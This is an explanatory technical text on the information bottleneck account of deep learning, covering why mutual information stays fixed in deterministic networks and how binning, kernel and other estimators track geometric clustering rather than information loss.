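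In their 2017 paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that diffusion spreads the weights over the many configurations with low training error, until the distribution of the weights reaches the highest entropy compatible with that error. They inferred that this also maximises H(X|T), the remaining uncertainty about the input. Since H(X) is fixed, I(X;T) would then be as small as the training error allows. This inference is the weak step, because the entropy of the weights describes a population of possible networks, while H(X|T) describes the inputs to one network. They left the rigorous analysis to later work.

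Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes joint work with Painsky and Tishby, gives a more detailed version. It divides a unit's weights into w*, their values at the end of the drift phase, and δw, the random movement accumulated since then. The unit's input is therefore w*·T + δw·T. If the first term is a signal and the second is independent noise, the information passing between two wide layers is at most

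½ · Σ log₂(1 + Aᵢ/λᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the strength of the signal in direction i and λᵢ is the strength of the random part. Diffusion increases λᵢ in directions that do not affect the training error. If Aᵢ/λᵢ drops from 15 to 1, the limit for that direction drops from 2 bits to 0.5.

At any one moment, however, δw is a fixed vector, so given the network's weights, δw·T is a function of the input and can carry information about it. Treating this term as noise assumes that w* is known but δw is not, whereas I(X;T) for a particular trained network is calculated with all the weights known.

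The thesis also reports that changing the batch size shifted the start of diffusion and compression together, in a roughly linear relationship. This is consistent with noise causing compression, but both start times could also depend on when the training error becomes small. Saxe and colleagues later tested the explanation more directly by training with the full data set at every step, which removes batch noise.

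Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also used diffusion to explain why depth helps. In their experiments, networks with one hidden layer had not reached a high Î(T;Y) after 10,000 epochs, while networks with six did so within 400. They argued that the time needed for diffusion grows exponentially with the amount of compression, so compressing in several small stages is faster than compressing all at once. In suitable units, compressing by 6 at once takes e⁶, or about 403, time steps. Three layers that each compress by 2 take 3e², or about 22, even if they compress one after another.

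### Distance from the theoretical optimum

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the equation for p(t|x) to test whether trained layers were near-optimal. For each layer, they used the label probabilities for each binned representation to calculate the optimal assignment of inputs to representations at many values of β. They then selected the β whose optimal assignment best matched the layer's actual assignment.

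Five layers, averaged over 50 networks, lay very close to the bottleneck curve. The best-fitting β fell with depth, as expected if deeper layers favour compression more strongly, and it matched the slope of the curve at each layer's position. However, the comparison used the 30-bin representations, so it shows that the binned layers are near-optimal summaries, but not necessarily that the unrounded activations passed between layers are.

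### From compression to generalisation

The case that compression improves generalisation has four premises:

1. **Low error requires a high I(T;Y).** *Information Losses in Neural Classifiers from Sampling* (2019) gives the relevant inequality. For two equally likely classes, it says that h(P) ≥ 1 − I(T;Y), where P is the error rate and h(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. If T carries half a bit about the label, every classifier that uses T has an error rate of at least 11%.
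2. **A finite sample gives a less reliable estimate of I(T;Y) when T has many possible values.** Tishby and Zaslavsky cite an earlier result by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, in which the possible error grows in proportion to K·|Y|/√n. Here K is the number of values of T, |Y| is the number of classes and n is the number of training examples. If many examples share each value of T, their labels show what to predict for it. If every input has its own value, the training labels give no guidance about a new input.
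3. **The effective number of values is about 2^I(X;T).** If 1,024 equally likely images share representations in groups of 32, there are 32 representations and I(X;T) is 5 bits. With unequal groups the relation is only approximate.
4. **Training lowers I(X;T) while preserving I(T;Y).** This is the compression phase.

Together, the premises imply that training makes performance on the sample a better guide to performance on new data. Tishby and Zaslavsky went further and concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization", but this does not follow. An upper bound on the error can show that a small I(X;T) is enough for good generalisation, but not that a large I(X;T) prevents it.

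Shwartz-Ziv's thesis gives the bound in a form that shows the value of each bit. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(gap between training error and expected error)² ≤ (2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n).

When the first term in the numerator dominates, removing one bit from I(X;T) halves the right-hand side, as does doubling the number of examples. Removing M bits therefore has the same effect as using 2^M times as many examples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the largest possible gap is about 0.23 at 10 bits and 0.16 at 9 bits. Using 20,000 examples at 10 bits also gives 0.16. For errors measured between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative with 10,000 examples once I(X;T) exceeds about 14 bits.

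The proof counts the possible two-class classifiers that see only T. Each one assigns a label to each of T's K values, so there are 2^K of them. A standard result bounds the generalization gap for all of them using the logarithm of their number, which is proportional to K. The thesis then replaces K with 2^I(X;T), assuming that the input has many dimensions and that its statistical dependencies are mostly local.

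This count treats the representation as fixed before the training examples are drawn, but a network learns its representation from those same examples. Suppose a layer memorises the correct label of every training input and gives every other input an arbitrary label. T then has two values and I(X;T) is at most 1 bit, so the formula gives a tiny gap between training and test error. Yet the training error is zero and the error on new inputs is about 50%. Shwartz-Ziv acknowledges that learning the representation from the training data can cause considerable over-fitting, but replies that diffusion prevents it in practice. This reply adds an assumption about stochastic gradient descent that the theorem does not prove. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) gives a later bound that also accounts for the complexity of the function that computes the representation.

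The premises also differ in the kind of information they require. The first concerns the true I(T;Y), which is always finite because it cannot exceed H(Y). The second requires T to have a finite number of values. The third and fourth both depend on the true I(X;T). The bound is vacuous if I(X;T) is infinite, as it usually is for a deterministic network with continuous inputs, and it never improves if I(X;T) is finite but constant during training.

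The 2017 experiment computed Î(X;T) from binned activations, but the network's later layers used the original ones. A fall in the binned estimate would support the argument directly only if the network itself rounded its activations to those 30 bins. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy noted in 2020 that no rigorous connection between the binned quantity and generalisation error was known. Shwartz-Ziv answers that computers have finite precision, so one can treat the variables as finely binned or slightly noisy. That makes I(X;T) finite, but a computer's rounding is far finer than 30 bins per neuron, and the two levels of rounding can give very different values of I(X;T).

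Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had identified a related difficulty. Randomly reshuffling which input pattern goes with which representation and label leaves every mutual information unchanged, even if it turns a simple rule into an extremely complicated one. They therefore made the label slightly random, more so near the boundary between the classes, so that the label probabilities reflect the geometry of the rule.

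## Why mutual information stays fixed in a deterministic network

The information-bottleneck account requires I(X;T) to fall during training, but in a deterministic network its true value almost never changes. It is infinite for continuous inputs and common activation functions, and for a finite data set it is almost always the logarithm of the number of examples throughout training.

### Continuous inputs

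Consider a single unit, T = tanh(X), where X is uniform between 0 and 1. Divide the interval into m equal parts, and let Xₘ be the part that contains X. Because tanh is strictly increasing, T determines X and therefore also Xₘ, which has an entropy of log₂ m bits. Xₘ is a function of X, so the data processing inequality gives

I(X;T) ≥ I(Xₘ;T) = log₂ m.

A thousand parts give about 10 bits, and a million give about 20. Since the number of parts, m, has no upper limit, I(X;T) must be infinite.

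Many layers have fewer units than the input has coordinates, so T does not determine X. For these layers, the proof instead rounds T to bins of width 1/m, giving Tₘ. X determines Tₘ, so I(X;T) is at least H(Tₘ). If T varies continuously, H(Tₘ) grows without limit as the bins shrink, so I(X;T) is infinite. Even one tanh unit whose input is a whole image carries infinitely many bits about the image if the pixel values are continuous.

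Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved a general theorem. (This is Bernhard Geiger.) It has two conditions:

- **Input:** at least part of the distribution of X has a probability density that is continuous on a closed, bounded region.
- **Activation function:** it either has a continuous and strictly positive slope, or is bi-Lipschitz. Bi-Lipschitz means that the distance between two outputs always lies between two fixed positive multiples of the distance between the inputs.

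Under these conditions, I(X;T) is infinite at every layer for almost every choice of weight matrices. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible weights. A matrix of zeros is one exception, but weights drawn from a normal distribution have probability 0 of being one. Tanh and the sigmoid function satisfy the slope condition. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero, is bi-Lipschitz.

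The proof tracks the dimension of the representation through the network, which is roughly the number of bits of entropy the rounded representation gains each time the bin width halves. A continuous input with N coordinates has dimension N. Almost any weight matrix preserves the dimension unless the next layer has fewer units than that dimension, and the activation function leaves it unchanged. If the 2017 network, with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units, had received 12 continuous inputs, halving a very small bin width would add about 10 bits at the first hidden layer and 3 at the last. Narrow layers slow the growth, but the entropy still goes to infinity as the bin width approaches zero.

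### A finite data set

I(X;T) was finite in the 2017 experiment because the input had only 4,096 equally likely patterns. It equals log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits whenever all the patterns have different representations.

They nearly always do. With a strictly increasing activation function, two inputs x and x′ share a first-layer representation only if w·(x − x′) = 0 for every unit's weight vector w. For any one pair, the weight vectors that satisfy this equation form a flat surface with no volume. The 4,096 patterns make about 8.4 million pairs, and 8.4 million such surfaces together still have no volume. Almost any weight vector therefore separates all the patterns, even in a layer with one unit. The weights 1, 2, 4, …, 2,048, for example, read the 12 digits as a binary number and give each pattern its own value. The same argument applies to each later layer, so for a data set D of distinct examples,

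I(X;T) = log₂ |D|.

The XOR network is an exception because its hand-picked weights are the same for both input digits. Changing one first-layer weight from 1 to 1.01 would separate (0, 1) from (1, 0) and raise I(X;T) from 1.5 bits to 2.

In the 2017 experiment, even the hidden layer with three units therefore carried all 12 bits throughout training. Its information about the label was constant too, because a representation that identifies the input has I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out. In this task, that is about 0.99 bits, even before training. The true values thus show neither a fitting phase nor a compression phase. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) recomputed the estimates for this network with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves converged to a constant 12 bits. Saxe and colleagues likewise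 attribute the 2017 findings to the assumptions made to obtain a finite value.

A result about almost every weight matrix leaves open whether training leads to one of the exceptions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) settled this for transformers, the architecture of most current language models. Nikolaou and colleagues considered the squared distance between the representations of two prompts as a function of the weights. With smooth activation functions such as tanh, this function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They ruled out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different representations.

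They then showed that a step of gradient descent cannot move a set of weights with positive volume into a set with none. A network with random initial weights therefore keeps all prompts distinct, with probability 1, after any finite number of steps. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and step sizes between 0 and 1, and it does not cover the limit of infinite training. In neural collapse, for example, the points of a class could approach one another forever while I(X;T) stays at log₂ |D|, and I(X;T) would drop to the entropy of the label only in the limit.

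The constancy also makes it hard to train networks with the bottleneck objective. On a finite data set, I(X;T) changes only when two representations merge or separate. Its gradient is therefore zero for almost all weights, so gradient descent cannot use it to update them.

### What differs for ReLU

ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so it satisfies neither of the theorem's conditions on the activation function. A ReLU network can map a whole region of inputs to one point.

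Amjad and Geiger illustrate this with a network that computes max(0, x − a) − max(0, x − a − b). Its output is 0 up to x = a, rises until x = a + b, and is constant after that. Suppose b = 0.1 and X is uniform over two intervals, from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1. If a is between 0.4 and 0.5, the whole slope lies in the gap between the intervals, so the output has two values and its mutual information with X is 1 bit. If a drops to 0.39, a small fraction of inputs fall on the slope and the mutual information becomes infinite. So ReLU can make the true mutual information finite, but through a jump rather than a gradual fall.

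Two inputs in a finite data set have the same representation in a ReLU layer only if every unit is inactive on both, apart from exceptions of measure zero. In a layer with random weights and no biases, each unit is inactive on a given input with probability 1/2, so the probability that all units are inactive is about 1 in 1,000 for ten units and below 1 in 10³⁰ for 100. Wide ReLU layers therefore start out with I(X;T) at or very near log₂ |D|, though training can change these probabilities.

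### Finite precision

The finite precision of computers, which Shwartz-Ziv invoked, and the finite number of pixel values in an image keep mutual information from being infinite in practice, but it usually still stays constant. Three 32-bit activations can carry at most 96 bits, which is far more than the 15.9 bits needed to tell 60,000 images apart.

Finite image resolution has the same effect. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 levels has up to 6,272 bits, and Geiger argues that a continuous distribution is an appropriate model for such a large set of possible inputs. If we treat the pixels as discrete, the argument for finite sets applies instead.

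The objection is correct in some cases. A layer limited to 96 bits cannot give every possible image its own representation, and the number of images it merges could change during training. Rounding can also merge examples within a data set. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 for inputs above about 9, so two examples get the same representation if every unit's input is above that point for both. The 30 bins used in the 2017 experiment merge far more examples, because the top bin contains the tanh output of every input above about 1.7.

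Nikolaou and colleagues searched for such collisions in six language models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They compared the last-token representations of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. They found none at any layer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the smallest distance between two prompts' representations was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They also appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest representations, and found no collisions among the resulting pairs, which numbered more than 343 billion per model.

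Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits did not produce collisions either. In the three models that the group compared with their full-precision versions, the smallest final-layer distance increased. This test only partly answers the objection, because coarse weights can still produce finely graded activations. I(X;T) can change if the activations themselves are coarsely rounded.

### When the input determines the label

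Adding noise to the activations makes I(X;T) finite, but *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) identifies three further problems with the bottleneck when each input has only one correct label.

First, the bottleneck curve becomes two straight lines. I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T) or H(Y), and the best representations reach whichever limit is lower. The curve rises with slope 1 to a corner, where T encodes the label and nothing else, and is flat after that. Minimising I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y) selects the corner for every β above 1 and a representation with no information for every β below 1. The jump in the XOR example therefore occurs whenever labels are deterministic, and varying β cannot trace the curve.

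Second, every point on the curve has a trivial solution. Suppose T is the correct label with probability α and a blank otherwise. T then carries α·H(Y) bits about the label and the same number about the input, so it is optimal. For ten equally likely digits and α = 0.5, both amounts are about 1.66 bits. This solution scores as well on the bottleneck objective as any other representation at the same point, even though it lacks structure one might want in a compressed representation of photographs, such as grouping border collies with golden retrievers before grouping either with teapots.

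Third, the layers of an accurate classifier cannot trade prediction for compression. If the network makes no errors, its last hidden layer must contain all H(Y) bits about the label, and the data processing inequality implies that every earlier layer must contain them too. The layers can therefore differ only in I(X;T). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that deeper layers favour compression more strongly, but their labels were partly random. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that all three problems persist approximately when labels are almost deterministic.

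They demonstrated the problems on the MNIST digits, using a hidden layer of two units with added noise. Varying β produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, one compact cluster per digit, and a single cluster for all the digits. To reach the intermediate points, they penalised the square of I(X;T), which gave solutions with ten, six, three and one clusters, but the groupings had no evident meaning. One three-cluster solution gave 1 and 7 a cluster each and put the other eight digits together, and repeated runs grouped the digits differently.

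### Information that is present and information that a decoder can extract

I(X;T) measures what an ideal decoder, with unlimited precision and computation, could learn about the input from T. A particular decoder may be able to extract much less, and processing can make existing information easier to extract. In the XOR network, for example, the input and the hidden layer carry the same 1 bit about the label, but a linear decoder explains none of the label's variance from the input and all of it from the hidden layer.

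Two representations can have the same mutual information even if one is much easier to classify. Suppose a network's output takes the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 with equal probability. A threshold at 1/2 classifies perfectly if the lower two values belong to one class and the upper two to the other, but it does no better than chance if the classes alternate. I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are the same in both cases. Amjad and Geiger use such examples to argue that the bottleneck objective does not ensure simple decisions or robustness to noise.

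In experiments, recovering a prompt from a model's representations depended heavily on the decoder. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, reconstructs a prompt from the representations at one layer. The representation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT starts with the first token, tries candidates until the model produces a matching vector, and then moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every token but took over an hour. An earlier method, designed to find approximate prompts, recovered nothing. SIPIT needs the model itself and the vectors at all positions. The last token's vector alone also identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future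 work.

### How much of its input each layer preserves

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured extractable information in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At each convolutional layer, they used a linear decoder to try to reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from its output. They fitted the decoder on one patch from each of 40,000 images and tested it on one from each of 8,000 others. Their measure, R², is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average patch.

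Among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, R² dropped sharply with depth in seven of the nine networks, from close to 1 at the first such layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. It fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2 and was 0.79 at the last layer of EfficientNet-B0. These values concern each layer's own input, so they do not show how much of the original photograph survives to that layer.

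The most consistent predictor of R² was how many dimensions a layer has to compress into its output. Spiridonov and colleagues measured this by counting the directions needed to account for 98% of the variance in the patches and dividing by the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet50 all map 1,152 numbers to 128, but the layer with the lowest ratio was the easiest to invert. The four ratios were 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and the corresponding R² values were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38.

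To separate the effect of training from that of architecture, the group replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones in the nine networks and in four more trained on small images. On average, the trained weights made the patches less recoverable in 10 of the 13 networks, but the differences were small. The mean change in R² ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18. Most of the fall in recoverability with depth therefore cannot come from training the layers' own weights.

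A low R² also does not prove that information is missing, because larger, nonlinear decoders recovered more from the layers that squeeze their input most. The reported values are therefore lower bounds. The comparison between trained and random weights is more reliable, since its sign was the same with the linear decoder and the largest decoder in 18 of 20 cases.

Spiridonov and colleagues also compared R² with exact mutual information in two simpler settings. For black-and-white patches of 3 × 3 pixels, they added noise to the outputs, because without it nearly every encoder would preserve all the information. Across encoders, the rank correlation between R² and the information retained was 0.97 with the best possible decoder and 0.85 with a linear one.

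For normally distributed patches modelled on four layers of ResNet18, mutual information and reconstruction R² often disagreed. With the same added noise, the trained filters in one layer carried 206 bits and random filters 261. In two deeper layers, the trained filters also carried less information than the random ones, yet at low noise their inputs were easier to reconstruct. The measures can disagree because R² weights each direction of the input by its variance, while mutual information counts every direction that stands out from the noise. If one direction has a variance of 99 and another a variance of 1, recovering only the first gives an R² of 0.99, and only the second, 0.01. But both directions carry the same number of bits if they are measured to the same relative precision.

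## How estimators turn distances into bits

In a deterministic network, the true I(X;T) almost never changes, so a falling curve in the information plane must reflect something other than a change in the true value. Bernhard Geiger's review explains that most estimators respond to distance, so the estimate falls when representations move closer together or form tighter clusters. Geiger concludes that compression in the information plane is often compatible with geometric compression, while a loss of information can often be ruled out.

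Parts of this argument predate Geiger. Schiemer and Ye had attributed compression in binned estimates to geometric effects, and Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues had argued that binned entropy is an adequate measure of clustering. Geiger extended the claim to a wide range of estimators, and to shrinking as well as clustering.

The argument concerns the horizontal axis of the information plane. The vertical axis is less of a problem, because I(T;Y) is always finite and an estimator with suitable settings and enough data can approximate it closely.

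### Eight points in bins

Suppose a layer with one unit maps eight equally likely inputs to −3.5, −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the sign of the activation gives the class. All eight values differ, so I(X;T) is 3 bits, and I(T;Y) is 1 bit.

A binning estimator divides the line into intervals, here of width 1 with borders at the whole numbers, and counts the share p̂(q) of examples that land in each bin q. For a deterministic network, the estimate is the entropy of these shares:

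Î(X;T) = −Σ p̂(q) · log₂ p̂(q).

Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate because it uses observed shares in place of unknown probabilities. Each of the eight points has its own bin, so the estimate is 3 bits, which is correct.

If training divides all the activations by 4, the points lie between −0.875 and 0.875, with four in the bin from −1 to 0 and four in the bin from 0 to 1, and the estimate drops to 1 bit. Training could instead gather each class near its own end of the line, with one class at −3.8, −3.6, −3.4 and −3.2 and the other at 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8. The points would again occupy only two bins, so the estimate would also be 1 bit.

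| Arrangement | Total variance | Variance within a class | True I(X;T) | Binned Î(X;T) | Binned Î(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.25 | 1.25 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Scaled by 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each class gathered near its own end | 12.3 | 0.05 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Both changes move the layer two bits to the left in the information plane at constant height, as a compression phase would, but neither removes any information about the input. In the gathered arrangement, the cloud of points even grows to more than twice its original variance. Binned entropy measures how many bins the representations occupy and how evenly they fill them, and a cloud can occupy fewer bins after either shrinking or clustering.

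Geiger illustrates the possible outcomes with 512 points in two dimensions that belong to four equally common classes. If the bins are wider than the spacing within a class but narrower than the gaps between classes, Î(X;T) can be as low as 2 bits, the entropy of the label. If the bins are wider than the gaps, nearly all the points share one bin, and both Î(X;T) and Î(T;Y) are close to zero. With very small bins, nearly every point has its own, so Î(X;T) is about 9 bits, or log₂ 512, and Î(T;Y) is 2 bits. Enlarging the bins has the same effect as shrinking the representations by the same factor.

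The estimates also depend on the position of the grid. If the bin borders move by half a bin relative to the eight scaled points, two points fall into the left bin, four into the middle one and two into the right one. The estimate of I(X;T) rises from 1 to 1.5 bits. The estimate of I(T;Y) drops from 1 to 0.5 bits because the middle bin now contains equal numbers of points from both classes, although each point's sign still gives its class without error.

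Bin occupancy may also explain why Î(X;T) rises early in training. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained networks whose hidden activations are either 0 or 1. In the information planes they present, Î(X;T) is highest at the first epoch, whereas binned estimates for real-valued networks usually rise before they fall. The suggested reason is that training starts with small random weights, which in a real-valued network produce activations close to zero that occupy only a few bins. A binary unit outputs 0 or 1 according to the sign of its input, however small, so the same weights produce a wide variety of patterns. On this account, part of the early rise in Î(X;T) in the 2017 experiment reflects activations spreading over more bins.

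### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate uses noise instead of bins. The researcher pretends that the layer adds normally distributed noise ε, with variance σ² in every coordinate, and estimates how much information T + ε carries about the input. If the N examples in the data set are the only possible inputs, T + ε follows a mixture of N normal distributions, one centred on each example's representation.

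The entropy of such a mixture has no closed formula. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, approximate it by comparing the bell curves two at a time. For curves of equal width, their approach gives

Î(X;T) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / (2σ²)) ],

where tᵢ is the representation of example i. The positions of the representations enter only through the distances between pairs.

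The inner sum is a soft count of neighbours. A representation in the same place as tᵢ adds 1, and one many noise widths away adds almost nothing. An example with k neighbours, including itself, therefore contributes log₂(N/k) to the average. If all the representations are far apart, the estimate is log₂ N. If they form K tight, well-separated clusters of equal size, it is log₂ K, and if they all lie close together, it is zero.

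The formula is an upper bound on the information in T + ε. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves, which for equal widths is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Replacing 2σ² with 8σ² gives a lower bound based on the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how little two distributions overlap. The two bounds differ noticeably only for pairs at intermediate distances, because the exponential is near 1 in both formulas for very close pairs and near 0 in both for very distant ones. Kolchinsky and Tracey proved that the bounds converge on the true value when the bell curves fall into well-separated groups, and that the remaining gap shrinks exponentially as the Bhattacharyya distance between groups increases. The estimator is therefore most accurate for the kind of representation a good classifier tends to produce.

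Saxe and colleagues used this estimator with a noise variance of 0.1. For the eight points, the estimator with that variance gives between 2.41 and 2.98 bits in the original arrangement, between 0.77 and 1.54 bits after scaling by 1/4, and between 1.17 and 1.55 bits after gathering the classes. These bounds are accurate for a network that adds noise of this size. The networks in question add no noise, so the estimate again drops because the distances change.

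To estimate information about the label, the estimator applies the same formula to each class separately and subtracts the average of these results from the result for all examples. The difference is large when examples have many more neighbours in their own class than expected from the class's share of the data.

### Matrix-based Rényi entropy

Another family of estimators avoids probability densities altogether. Sánchez Giraldo, Rao and Príncipe introduced it in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels* (2012). The calculation starts from an N × N matrix A that records how similar each pair of representations is:

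Aᵢⱼ = (1/N) · exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / σ²).

The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N of this matrix are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part of probabilities. Substituting them into Rényi's entropy, a generalisation of the ordinary (Shannon) entropy with an adjustable order α, gives

S_α = 1/(1 − α) · log₂ Σ λᵢ^α.

As α approaches 1, this becomes −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ, which has the same form as Shannon's entropy.

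The eigenvalues depend on how the points are grouped. If all the representations are far apart, A is nearly zero off the diagonal, each eigenvalue is about 1/N, and the entropy is log₂ N. If all of them coincide, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the entropy is zero. K tight classes of equal size produce K eigenvalues of 1/K and an entropy of log₂ K. For α = 2, the eigenvalues drop out of the formula and leave only the distances:

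S₂ = −log₂ [ (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−2‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / σ²) ].

With σ² = 0.4, the eight points give 2.98 bits in the original arrangement, 1.52 bits after scaling and 1.54 bits after gathering.

Estimating mutual information also requires a similar matrix for the inputs. The joint entropy S(X,T) is computed from the entry-by-entry product of the two matrices, after rescaling. The mutual information estimate is S(X) + S(T) − S(X,T). If the input kernel is so narrow that all inputs count as entirely different, S(X) and S(X,T) both equal log₂ N and cancel, so the estimate equals S(T), the entropy of the representations.

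*Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy* (Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to VGG16, a large convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Earlier versions computed one matrix per filter and multiplied the matrices together, but with hundreds of filters the products tended towards zero. Wickstrøm and colleagues instead treated the whole output of a layer as one long vector. They calculated each estimate from a batch of 100 examples, so no entropy could exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

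On the training images, several layers of VGG16 went through a fitting phase and then a compression phase, but only the output layer compressed on the test images at the same stages of training. A geometric explanation is that the network pulls training images of the same class together more tightly than new images, though Wickstrøm and colleagues did not measure the distances separately.

They chose the width σ for each layer by finding the value at which the similarity matrix best matched an ideal matrix based on the labels, with high values for pairs in the same class and values near zero for other pairs. They searched between 0.1 and 10 times the average distance between examples and smoothed the result over successive batches. If all the distances shrink by half, the best width does too, and the estimate returns to its previous value once the smoothing has caught up. This version of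 the estimator therefore responds to clustering but hardly to uniform shrinking. The labels also influence the estimate of I(X;T), because they determine the scale at which two representations count as similar.

### Nearest neighbours and neural estimators

Nearest-neighbour estimators infer entropy from the spacing between points. For a layer with m units,

Ĥ(T) = (m/N) · Σ log₂ rᵢ + constant,

where rᵢ is the distance from representation i to its k-th nearest neighbour. Saxe and colleagues used k = 2 and added 10⁻¹⁶ to each distance so that coinciding points would not give an infinite result. They reported only changes in Ĥ(T), reasoning that under noise of fixed size this entropy differs from the mutual information by a constant.

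Halving every distance lowers the estimate by one bit per unit, or 10 bits for a layer of ten units. Dividing the eight points by 4 lowers it by 2 bits, as with bins. Gathering each class into a cluster reduces the spacing from 1 to 0.2 and, with k = 1, lowers the estimate by log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Unlike the other estimators, this one does not depend on the gap between the classes as long as each point's nearest neighbours belong to its own cluster. The estimate can also be arbitrarily negative, because the logarithm of a distance has no lower bound.

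Neural estimators train a second network to estimate mutual information. In the best-known method, mutual information neural estimation (MINE), this network receives pairs of an input and a representation, some genuine and some shuffled, and learns to give the genuine pairs higher scores. The better it separates the two kinds, the larger the lower bound on I(X;T). Related variational methods replace an unknown probability distribution with one that a network can learn, for example by training a decoder to reconstruct the input from the representation.

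For MINE and the variational methods, Geiger leaves the link to geometry unclear. If the estimator's network is limited in size, it may not distinguish nearby representations, which would lower the estimate as they cluster. But the estimate also depends on that network's architecture and training, and no formula connects it to the distances. The first half of Geiger's argument still applies to these methods. Where the true I(X;T) is infinite, a finite estimate reflects the limits of the estimator as well as the representation.

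### Bin width and noise variance

Every estimator based on bins or kernels has a length scale, which is the bin width, the standard deviation of the noise or the kernel width. The estimate depends on the distances between representations relative to this scale. Nothing in the network determines the right scale, because the network uses neither bins nor noise.

Saxe and colleagues showed how much the choice of bins can matter by re-running the 2017 experiment with different ones. They spaced the bins equally over the input to each unit's tanh function rather than over its output, which makes the output bins much narrower near −1 and 1. With these bins, most layers of the same kind of tanh network no longer showed compression.

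They also binned the activations at full machine precision, and most layers stayed at the true value of 12 bits. Only the highest and smallest layers lost information, near the very end of training, when rounding merged tanh outputs very close to −1 or 1. This loss is real in the network as implemented, but it is far smaller and later than the compression phase in the original plots.

Kernel density estimates with a noise variance of 0.1 gave similar results to the original bins, with somewhat less compression. This agreement is weak evidence that either estimator measures information, because both respond to distance, and a bin width and a noise level of similar size tend to produce similar curves.

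Because of the length scale, two networks that compute the same function can have different estimates. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a linear network with one hidden unit, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Dividing w₁ by 10 and multiplying w₂ by 10 leaves every output, and therefore the test error, exactly as it was. If the input is normal with variance 1, the information after adding noise is

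½ · log₂(1 + w₁²/σ²).

With σ² = 0.1, the estimate is 1.73 bits when w₁ = 1 and 0.07 bits when w₁ = 0.1. The estimates therefore do not provide a common unit for comparing architectures, as true mutual information would.

One remedy is to make the bin width a fixed fraction of the cloud's diameter, but this assumes that uniform shrinking should not affect the estimate. For unbounded activation functions such as ReLU, Saxe and colleagues instead trained the network first, then divided the range between its smallest and largest activations over all of training into 100 equal bins. This fits the bin width to the network's activations and keeps it constant during training, but a single large value late in training can widen the bins used for every earlier epoch.

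### Why wide layers stay at log₂ |D|

Two representations share a bin only if they fall into the same interval on every unit. Suppose any two of 10,000 images do so on a given unit with probability 1/2, independently of the other units. There are about 50 million pairs of images. In a layer of ten units, about 49,000 pairs share a bin. In a layer of 30 units, the expected number is below one, so the estimate is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, and it stays there unless training makes the images' representations far more alike. Real units are correlated, so it takes more of them to saturate the estimate.

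Kernel estimates saturate for a similar reason. If two representations differ by 0.2 on each unit and the noise variance is 0.1, the exponential is about 0.14 in a layer of ten units and about two billionths in a layer of 100. At a noise level that reveals clusters in a narrow layer, every example in a wide layer appears isolated.

The curves for the wide layers of convolutional networks therefore barely change. Geiger notes that convolutional layers appear to act as invertible functions on the data set throughout training. The estimates match the true value, but the information plane can therefore miss geometric compression. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues found that convolutional networks do tend to compress geometrically, and that the high dimension of their layers hides this in the information plane.

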